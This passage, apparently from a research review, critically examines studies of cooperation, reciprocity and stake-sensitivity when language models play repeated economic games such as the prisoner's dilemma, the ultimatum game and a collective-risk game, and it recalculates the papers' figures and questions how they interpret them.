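A bigger problem is that the nine frontier models played different numbers of trials, from 304 for Gemini 3 Pro to 521 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the cooperation games, the counts range from 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The counts would be equal if each model had played every script once in every game, so small differences between these models' averages may come from missing or repeated matches.

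### Similar coordination, very different cooperation

In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. Affonso calls this a 48-fold divergence, but the ratio is so large mainly because the lowest rate is close to zero. Without GPT-5 Nano, the divergence would be 11-fold.

The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is a steadier measure. It is about 0.5 for the 25 cooperation rates, compared with 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for games that test how many steps ahead a player reasons about the others. Affonso also finds that the models behave alike in competitive games such as auctions.

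Extended reasoning before each move made little difference to how often models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without it and 39.3 per cent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5 per cent with it.

Some defections in these games are cooperative. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, T is 7, R is 3 and S is 0, so two players who take turns defecting while the other cooperates average 3.5 points each per round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

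In one of the three bargaining games, two players simultaneously demand shares of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Affonso found that models with higher cooperation rates did not demand less. This is not very surprising, because even a selfish player should demand half if it expects the other player to do so. The models rank differently again in trust games, in which one player hands over tokens and hopes to get some back. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time in the cooperation games, but its trust score of 0.59 was slightly above the average for Anthropic's models, 0.57.

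### Responses to cooperation and defection

The table shows how often selected models cooperated overall, after the opponent had cooperated, and after it had defected. The rates pool all ten cooperation games. The last column, calculated from Affonso's counts, shows how often the opponent had cooperated in the previous round. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection | Opponent had cooperated |
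|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier group** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 52 |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 | 53 |
| **Mostly small models** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 62 |
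| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 31 |

Most of the models clearly reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6's rates differ by 88 percentage points, close to tit-for-tat's 100. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a separate experiment that supports this result for recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 together cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous opponents and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. All three showed this gap, which was largest for Claude and smallest for GPT-5.2. Each model had only ten runs per condition, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

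Affonso classifies the Claude models, among others, as "strict reciprocators" and the three Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders". His threshold for a grudge-holder is a forgiveness rate below 3 per cent. GPT-4.1's rate is 1.5 per cent, yet he lists it as a strict reciprocator.

He also likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger, but low forgiveness fits tit-for-tat just as well. A model that held lasting grudges would cooperate less often even after its opponent had cooperated. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 77.5 per cent of such cases, less than the Claude models, but much of the gap comes from the final round. It never cooperated in round ten, which is one of the nine rounds in which a model can respond to an earlier move. If its opponents cooperated about as often in round nine as in other rounds, Gemini 3 Pro returned cooperation about 87 per cent of the time in rounds two to nine.

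Of the 25 models, only Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less after cooperation than after defection. Affonso suggests that it may have learned contrarian reasoning in training, or that the pattern is a side effect of training on human ratings.

Pooling different games could also produce the pattern. Suppose a model ignores its opponents and cooperates 10 per cent of the time in one game and 30 per cent in another of equal length. If opponents cooperate 80 per cent of the time in the first game and 20 per cent in the second, the model's pooled cooperation rate is 14 per cent after an opponent cooperates and 26 per cent after one defects. Llama 3.3 reciprocated when Pal and colleagues tested it on a single prisoner's dilemma. Only separate figures for each game could show whether it did the reverse in Affonso's experiment.

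### How opponents affect the averages

After the first round, a tit-for-tat player copies its opponent's previous move, so its average cooperation rate depends on whom it meets. Affonso's two groups met different opponents. Of the 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma, nine cooperate with a steady cooperator from the first or second round onward. The small models faced these scripts too, but they also played GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which defect nearly all the time.

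Comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how much this may matter. From the second round on, their cooperation rates were:

- Opus 4.6: 0.72 × 92.8 + 0.28 × 4.5 ≈ 68 per cent
- Haiku 4.5: 0.50 × 68.5 + 0.50 × 5.1 ≈ 37 per cent

If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to each move as before, its cooperation rate would have been 0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1 ≈ 51 per cent. The gap between the two models would have shrunk from 31 points to 17.

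This correction is probably too large, because some of Haiku's opponents may have defected in response to its defections. A fairer comparison would use only the matches against scripts, which both models played. Still, Haiku returned cooperation much less often than Opus did, so differences between their opponents are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Cooperation in the last round

Cooperating in the announced last round brings no later reward. The table shows the percentage of games in which each model cooperated in selected rounds.

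| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |

The samples in this analysis seem to be larger than the 7 to 20 games per model that Affonso states, which would make the figures very uncertain. His percentages for Opus 4.6 are all multiples of 1/72, and he lists 72 cooperation trials for that model.

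He says that Anthropic's frontier models cooperate 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. That fits three of the four models, but Sonnet 4.5 drops to 32.2 per cent. He measures the effect of the approaching end as the change from round nine to round ten, which is close to zero for Opus 4.6. This leaves out a fall in its cooperation of more than 20 points between rounds five and nine. Opus 4.6 may have begun to defect before the last round, or the scripted opponents may have given it more reason to retaliate as the games went on.

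Affonso concludes that most Claude models treat cooperation as a goal in itself, and points out that they often mention fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning. However, a model that just copied its opponent's last move would also cooperate in round ten whenever the opponent had cooperated in round nine.

Pal and colleagues' results for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 also count against his reading. That model cooperated in the last round of ten-round games but never in single-round games. If it valued cooperation for its own sake, it should have cooperated in both. Testing the newer Claude models in single-round games would show whether they differ.

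The Gemini models are easier to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in round nine of more than half its games but never in round ten, so it must have taken the announced length into account. Against scripts that reciprocate, waiting until the last round to defect earns more than defecting earlier.

### Changes between generations

Affonso reports in the abstract that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations, while that of Google's models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. The OpenAI comparison starts with a "mini" model and ends with a smaller "nano" one. Separating the product lines gives more mixed results.

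| Product line | Cooperation rate (%), oldest version first |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 70.4 (4.5), 71.5 (4.6) |
| Claude Sonnet | 69.0 (4.5), 70.9 (4.6) |
| Gemini Flash | 8.3 (2.0), 28.5 (2.5), 56.8 (3) |
| Gemini Pro | 56.2 (3), 35.7 (3.1) |
| GPT mini | 50.3 (4o), 38.5 (4.1), 6.3 (5) |
| GPT nano | 15.1 (4.1), 1.5 (5) |
| Full-size GPT | 53.7 (4.1), 23.0 (5.3), 48.4 (5.4) |

The rise in the Flash line and the fall in the mini line are large, and each is based on hundreds of trials per model. But Google's Pro line moved in the opposite direction from its Flash line, and GPT-5.4 reversed most of GPT-5.3's drop, so neither company's models follow a single trend. Claude's rates hardly changed, though Affonso tested only two successive versions of each line.

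He warns that a business replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. In his data, the defection rate rises from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, less than double. The 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

The strategies that Zúñiga Bolívar had models write in advance suggest a different trend for OpenAI's models. When the prompt described the game directly and runs began with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, the aggressive agents took over in 14 per cent of runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 2 per cent with GPT-5.4 Mini's. For Claude, the figure fell only from 4 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2 per cent with Sonnet 4.6. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because writing a strategy on request is a different task from choosing moves, but a decline seen in one task may not appear in the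 other.

### Does training explain the differences between companies?

Affonso says that the company that made a model is the dominant predictor of how much it cooperates. The average cooperation rate is 60 per cent for Anthropic's six models, 35 per cent for Google's six and 30 per cent for OpenAI's eight. But four of Anthropic's models were frontier models that played only against scripted opponents, compared with two of Google's and three of OpenAI's. Averaging these models separately from the rest gives a fairer comparison of the companies.

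| Company | Frontier group (%) | Small models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 70 | 40 |
| Google | 46 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 42 | 22 |

Anthropic leads in both columns, so its lead doesn't come only from the choice of opponents. Among the small models, however, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o Mini both cooperated more than Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent, a wider spread than the gap between any two company averages. In a test of whether the wording of the models' written reasoning clusters by company, only Anthropic's models formed a tight group, so the reasoning doesn't support a "strategic fingerprint" for every company either.

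Affonso thinks that models learn to reason about games from broadly similar text, while each company's later training determines how cooperative they become. This later training, called post-training or alignment, teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Anthropic also trains its models on a written set of principles, which Affonso thinks may explain the models' consistency. He acknowledges that his data can't establish the cause. A proper test would compare the same model before and after post-training, but the companies have not released the earlier "base" versions of their leading closed models. The available evidence therefore comes from open-weight models.

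Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared the base and aligned versions of 120 language models. They used 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation, prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes (a coordination game). Each model received the game up to the decision, and its prediction was the probability it gave to a word such as "accept". The base version's predictions correlated more closely with people's choices in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. The base version still led by about five to one when both versions received the same prompt format.

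The aligned versions predicted better when there were no earlier moves to consider. They won most comparisons for the first rounds of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, and 57 of 71 for one-shot games. Their predictions for one-shot games were also closer to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts models towards what people should do in theory and away from what people actually do, such as bluffing and retaliating.

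This is good evidence that post-training changes a model's predictions of how people will behave in repeated games. But it is only weak evidence of how the model itself will play, since a model can predict retaliation without retaliating. It also doesn't support the idea that alignment makes models more cooperative.

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters at three stages: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two or the last forty rounds.

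In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with forty rounds visible, the base models cooperated about 54 per cent of the time. Depending on the payoffs, cooperation fell to 13 to 16 per cent after training on example answers and 9 to 12 per cent after the final training stage. In a public goods game, the base models contributed 57 to 60 per cent of the time and the fully trained ones 31 to 42 per cent. Showing more history reduced cooperation by an average of 11 percentage points in the fully trained models but only about 1 point in the base models.

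Post-training made these models cooperate less, and most of the fall came from training on example answers rather than from the training on preferences that Affonso emphasises. However, the base models may not have been cooperating deliberately in the prisoner's dilemma. Their cooperation rate of 54 per cent hardly changed with the payoffs and was close to the 50 per cent that random choice would produce. They did not choose at random in every game, since they cooperated about 87 per cent of the time in one where cooperation is rewarded only if enough players join in. The fall in the prisoner's dilemma could still be a change from near-random play to deliberate defection rather than the loss of a tendency to cooperate.

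The names of the moves also affect how much an aligned model cooperates. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tracked which move the aligned version of Llama-3-8B favoured after each of its 32 layers. In a prisoner's dilemma with moves named "Cooperate" and "Defect", the probability of cooperating rose to 0.95 near the end, and then the final layer cut it to 0.39. With neutral labels, this late rise disappeared, so it can't explain differences between companies in Affonso's games, where the moves were named with random letters.

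## Changing the size of the payoffs and the wording of the game

Renaming the moves changed Llama-3-8B's choices although the payoffs stayed the same. An experimenter can also multiply every payoff by the same number, which changes the payoffs but not the incentives. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, in which the same model played both sides.

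### Why the scale should not matter

The game uses penalties, which players should keep low. A player gets 0 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 10 for cooperating with a defector. The experimenters multiply these penalties by a scale factor, λ. At λ = 0.01 the largest penalty is 0.1, and at λ = 1,000 it is 10,000.

Against grim trigger, a player who cooperates for all ten rounds gets a total penalty of 20, while one who always defects gets 54 (0 in the first round and 6 in each of the other nine). Changing the scale multiplies both totals by the same factor, so a player who only wants the lowest total has no reason to play differently.

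An earlier version of the paper tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large at payoff scales of 0.1, 1 and 10, in 1,800 games, and added three small open-weight models. The latest version instead tests six newer models at ten scales, in 12,000 games. In both versions, half the players receive the instruction "You are cooperative" and half receive "You are selfish". In the latest version, neither player sees the other's instruction.

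### What changed by model and language

The table gives the percentage of moves on which each model cooperated in the latest version, at eight of the ten scales.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 42.7 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
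| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 80.0 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.1 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |

Every model's cooperation rate varied more than chance would explain, but the direction differed between models. Between the smallest and largest scales, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Nano became much more cooperative, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended where it began, and the other three became less cooperative. The average for the five models other than Grok moved by less than 5 points across all ten scales.

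The earlier version concluded that higher stakes make language models more cooperative. All three of its large models cooperated more at payoff scales of 1 and 10 than at 0.1, though the increase for Mistral Large was very small. In its small open-weight models, cooperation was highest at scales of 1 and 10 and in some cases fell at 100 and 1,000. Results from the newer models don't support a general rule.

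Even Grok's large rise doesn't look like a response to stakes. Its cooperation rate falls by 22 points between scales of 10 and 100, then recovers at 1,000. It also dips at 0.5, where the penalties are 0, 1, 3 and 5. The best-known version of the game uses the same numbers, but with 3 as the reward for joint cooperation rather than the penalty for joint defection. A model that recalled that version could mistake defection for cooperation. This is only a guess, and it would not explain the drop at 100.

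The effect of scale also depends on the language. In English, Grok cooperated on 14 per cent of moves at a scale of 0.01 and on all of them at 10. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation in French fell from 65 to 40 per cent as the scale rose from 0.01 to 1,000. In Vietnamese, the model never cooperated more than 30 per cent of the time.

The Arabic and Chinese prompts have a serious fault, because they list penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. If the player treats bigger numbers as better, the option that counts as cooperation scores higher whatever the opponent does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), so a selfish choice can be recorded as cooperation. The latest version of the paper therefore does not attribute any difference in cooperation levels to language alone. The earlier version grouped Arabic and Chinese together as languages that encourage unconditional play, and called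 the effect "linguistic-cultural priming". If it used the same prompts, the shared fault could have produced that grouping.

The other three prompts don't have this problem, and the models still played differently across them. At a scale of 1, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86 per cent of the time in English, 55 per cent in French and 50 per cent in Vietnamese.

### Identifying a strategy from ten moves

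Huynh and colleagues also classified each player's sequence of moves as one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. In the latest version, a program first checks which strategies would have produced all ten moves. Several often fit, as in games where nobody defects. A small neural network then chooses among those that fit. If none fits, it picks the strategy that the moves most resemble.

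The network learned from artificial games in which players followed one of the four rules with occasional errors. It identified the right rule in 98.5 per cent of new games of this kind, and in 81 per cent when players made errors on a fifth of their moves. We can infer little from these figures about players that follow none of the four rules, and most of the models' conditional play is of that kind. No rule exactly fits 94.6 per cent of the games labelled tit-for-tat or 97.1 per cent of those labelled win-stay lose-shift. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano depart from the nearest rule on about two moves in ten. The earlier version used a similar network and kept the 81 per cent of records that the network classified most confidently, but a confident classification doesn't show that a model was following the rule.

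Reciprocity can also be measured directly, without the labels. Averaged over the player's own last move, the opponent's cooperation raised the player's chance of cooperating next by 24 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 14 to 19 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok. It lowered the chance by 10 points for Qwen3 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In all six models, the player's own last move mattered more than the opponent's. This is probably partly because the instruction to be cooperative or selfish stays the same throughout the game, which gives the player a reason to repeat its last move.

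### The contrast with evolutionary theory

The four labels allow a comparison with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones attract imitators. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen in a population of 100 players who occasionally copy one another. If another player does better by d points per round before scaling, the chance of copying that player is

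1/(1 + e^(−0.1λd)).

For an advantage of one point, the chance of copying is 52.5 per cent at a scale of 1, 73.1 per cent at 10 and almost 100 per cent at 100. At very small scales, the chance is close to 50 per cent and all four rules stay common. At large scales, small advantages become decisive and constant defection takes over. With errors on 5 per cent of moves, the long-run share of constant defection rises from 27 per cent at a scale of 0.01 to 61 per cent at 1 and 97 per cent at 10.

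The language models showed the opposite trend. In the latest version, the share of games labelled constant defection, pooled over five models, fell from 44 per cent at 0.01 to 28 per cent at 1,000. In the earlier version, it fell from about 39 per cent at 0.1 to 18 per cent at 10.

The earlier version says that, read literally, this falsifies the theory's prediction. The latest calls it a descriptive contrast, which is more accurate because the theory doesn't predict that an individual player will defect more when the stakes rise. Scale matters in the calculation only because it makes imitators more sensitive to differences in earnings. In the standard model of an infinite population without chance events, multiplying the payoffs speeds up the population's change but doesn't alter its path or end point. The language models were not imitating anyone, so neither result applies to them directly.

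### Caution, training or misread numbers

Greater caution at high stakes would not obviously lead to cooperation. In any one round, cooperating brings a penalty of 2 or 10 and defecting brings 0 or 6, so a player afraid of the worst outcome should defect. Over ten rounds, a cautious player might cooperate to avoid retaliation. Neither kind of caution would explain why Grok cooperated less at 100 than at either 10 or 1,000.

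Huynh and colleagues argue that the models are not simply reproducing a human response to stakes, partly because much of the change occurs at scales of 1 or below, where people would notice no meaningful difference. But the earlier version describes the penalties as years in prison, so the worst outcome rises from about five weeks at a scale of 0.01 to ten years at a scale of 1, a difference people would notice. A better argument is that human experiments usually find small effects, while the models' responses are sometimes large and often in opposite directions.

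The earlier version attributes its results to training. It suggests that companies reward helpful, prosocial answers, and that models have learned from human text to cooperate more when mistakes have worse consequences. Neither would explain why half of the newer models cooperated less at the largest payoff scale than at the smallest. Differences in training may explain why the models behaved differently, but this experiment can't test that.

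There is better evidence that some models misread small numbers. At a scale of 0.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated on about 26 per cent of moves when told to be cooperative and 50 per cent when told to be selfish. At 0.25, the figures were about 47 and 27 per cent. The instruction's effect reversed, but the overall cooperation rate hardly changed. The effect also reversed between these scales for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Below the scale at which the reversal occurs, no penalty in the prompt is greater than 1.

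A model that mistook the small decimal penalties for rewards would behave this way. Mutual defection would seem to give each player 0.6 and mutual cooperation only 0.2, so a model told to be cooperative would defect. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated less when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish, at every payoff scale. Qwen3 cooperated on 7 per cent of moves under the cooperative instruction and 80 per cent under the selfish one. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the story does not make clear whether being cooperative means cooperating with the partner in crime or with the interrogators. Misreading penalties as rewards could have the same effect. Asking the models which outcome is best for them, as Fontana and colleagues did with other rules of the game, would help to separate these explanations.

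The 2025 precursor, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, reports one such misreading by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which appeared to maximise its penalties when playing in Vietnamese at a scale of 0.1. The paper infers this from the model's frequent defection rather than from a test of its understanding. But a selfish player trying to maximise its own penalty would cooperate, because cooperating brings a larger penalty whatever the opponent does. Only players trying to maximise their joint penalty would settle on mutual defection. The paper's description of the game also orders the penalties as if they were rewards.

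Number formatting is unlikely to be the main reason cooperation changes with payoff scale. Showing Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation rate by about 1 point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 with three decimals throughout changed it by 9.6 points. These results don't show whether the model treated lower numbers as better. Huynh and colleagues propose a version of the game that ranks the outcomes from best to worst instead of using numbers.

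### Changing the incentives

Changing the incentives themselves is a better test of whether models respond to payoffs. In a three-player public goods game, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* varied the multiplier applied to the common pot. With multipliers of 1.1, 2 and 2.9, a contribution of 10 returned 3.67, 6.67 and 9.67 to the contributor, so the personal cost of contributing fell from 6.33 to 0.33. As expected, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all contributed more as the multiplier rose, although keeping the money was still more profitable in each round.

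In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the payoffs to turn a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1, into a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Joint cooperation gives a player a higher payoff than defecting on a cooperator (R > T ≥ P > S), so the best reply to cooperation is now to cooperate, though the best reply to defection is still to defect.

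Many models cooperated more when the payoffs were changed to those of a stag hunt, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often still defected, which is the safe option. Games between copies of a model are hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B had already cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so their cooperation in the stag hunt doesn't show that they noticed the change. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 had more room to adapt, since they had scored between 31 and 49 points in the original game, where constant mutual defection gives 32. But joint defection is also an equilibrium in the stag hunt, so a player who expects the other to defect has no reason to switch.

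An opponent that alternates between cooperation and defection provides a clearer comparison. Because this opponent never reacts, the best reply in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round. In the stag hunt, the best reply is to match the opponent's move (if T ≥ P). A player that defects throughout both games is ignoring the new incentives.

The same study found stronger evidence of habit in rock-paper-scissors. In the usual game, the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues tripled what a player wins or loses when paper beats rock, from 1 point to 3. In the new equilibrium, each player chooses scissors 60 per cent of the time and the other two moves 20 per cent each. Against an opponent who plays this way, rock loses 3 points a fifth of the time and wins 1 point three-fifths of the time, so it averages zero, as do the other two moves.

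Many models kept choosing each move about a third of the time. An opponent could exploit this by always playing paper, which would win 3 points against rock and lose 1 against scissors, for an average gain of two-thirds of a point per round. But when both players choose at random in equal thirds, each averages zero, just as in the new equilibrium, so the mistake is visible only in how often they choose each move.

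### Offers that can and cannot be refused

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The dictator game is the same except that the second player cannot reject the proposal. A proposer who only wants money should therefore offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game.

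In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models make single proposals in both games. The sums ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and each model answered 150 times per condition. The table shows the average share offered in the ultimatum game for sums up to 20,000 rupees. In the human experiment on which they based their design, the average offer was 19 per cent.

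| Model | Average ultimatum offer (%) | Offered more than in the dictator game? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | No |
| GPT-4o | 34 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | Yes, except at 200,000 rupees |
| GPT-4 | 23 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20 | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6 | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | No |

Polachek and colleagues call the five models with a "yes" strategically sophisticated. The other five gave more to someone who could not refuse than to someone who could, which is hard to explain by self-interest or fairness. The old GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly passed this test and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed it, so passing is not a sign of general ability.

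The size of an offer is harder to interpret. The instructions, copied from the human experiment, say that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and that a proposer who expects this should offer the minimum. A model that makes a tiny offer may therefore be following this hint. DeepSeek R1 did more than follow the hint. It almost always gave nothing in the dictator game, most often offered one rupee in the ultimatum game, and sometimes offered much more after considering in its written reasoning whether the responder would refuse.

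Stake size also has a different role here than in the rescaled prisoner's dilemma, because people in the human experiment rejected low offers less often when the sums were large. A proposer who knew this could safely offer a smaller share at high stakes, and human proposers did. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its share steadily as the stakes rose, and its offers were already far below those of people. Nine of the ten models also tended to offer less when told that they already had 493 rupees, although this did not change the terms of the division. The human experiment found no significant effect of prior wealth.

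### Payoffs against wording

Outside the laboratory, payoffs come with a description of the situation. In GT-HarmBench, a set of 1,535 scenarios, the 15 models tested made socially harmful choices in 39 per cent of cases. An average like this doesn't separate the effect of the payoffs from the effect of the description. To separate them, a study has to present the same payoffs in different words.

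Georgousis and colleagues made this comparison by renaming the moves of their prisoner's dilemma after the stag and the hare while keeping its payoffs. Most of the stronger models played much as before, but Mistral Large became less consistent and took longer to adapt to its opponents. Several models also became less consistent in rock-paper-scissors when the rules reversed which move beats which, although the new game is as simple as the old one. In both games, changing the payoffs caused more difficulty than changing the names.

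Huynh and colleagues' rescaling experiment varied both the scale of the payoffs and the language of the prompt. Differences in how the five main models responded to scale accounted for 17.9 per cent of the variation in their average cooperation rates, and differences in how they responded to language accounted for a similar share, 17.0 per cent. Part of the language figure may come from the faulty Arabic and Chinese instructions.

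Even repeating an instruction can change a model's offers. Polachek and colleagues used an ultimatum game prompt that began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When they repeated this instruction near the end of the prompt, seven of the ten models made larger offers.

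## Six players and a shared risk of loss

Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the best play unchanged, but in the collective-risk game, devised to model climate cooperation, changing one probability can shift the best plan from giving nothing to giving away half of one's money. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,950 of these games played with five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Several of the researchers had also worked on the rescaling experiment.

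### The turning point at one half

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they simultaneously put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then see what everyone gave. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, all players keep what they did not contribute. If it holds less, a single lottery wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. Nobody gets their contributions back in either case.

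An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If all six contribute this fair share, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, which is worth (1 − p) × 40 on average. The two plans are equally good when

20 = (1 − p) × 40, or p = 1/2.

If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 36 units when p = 0.1 and 4 when p = 0.9. If everyone contributes the fair share, each player keeps 20 in both cases. A group that wants the highest average payoff should therefore contribute nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 units in total when it is above.

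For any p below 1, it is an equilibrium for everyone to give nothing, because one player can add at most 40 units and so cannot reach 120 alone. Reaching exactly 120 is an equilibrium only if nobody contributes more than 40p. A player who contributes x keeps 40 − x. If that player gives nothing instead, the group misses the target and the player's expected payoff is (1 − p) × 40, so contributing is at least as good when x ≤ 40p. At p = 0.9 the limit is 36, so even an uneven split in which one player gives 30 and the other five give 18 each is stable. At p = 0.1 the limit is 4, so six players would contribute at most 24 in total and the group cannot reach 120 in equilibrium.

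These calculations assume that players care only about average payoffs. A cautious player might prefer a guaranteed 20 to a 90 per cent chance of 40. In a standard model of risk aversion, an amount w has the value w^(1−γ), where γ is 0 for a player indifferent to risk and rises with caution. The guaranteed 20 is at least as good when 20^(1−γ) ≥ 0.9 × 40^(1−γ), which means γ must be at least about 0.85. Once γ reaches 1, the player prefers the guaranteed 20 however small the risk of ending with nothing. Contributing the fair share at p = 0.1 is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

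Caution is no reason to contribute when p is 0, or when the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer reach it, because contributing then costs the player money without reducing anyone's risk of loss.

### Self-play at eleven levels of risk

Six copies of the same model played ten games at each risk level from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The table shows the average number of units each player contributed at four of these levels. The last two columns cover all eleven levels, and the loss is measured against the best average payoff a group could have had.

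| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Games reaching 120 (%) | Payoff lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2 | 57 |
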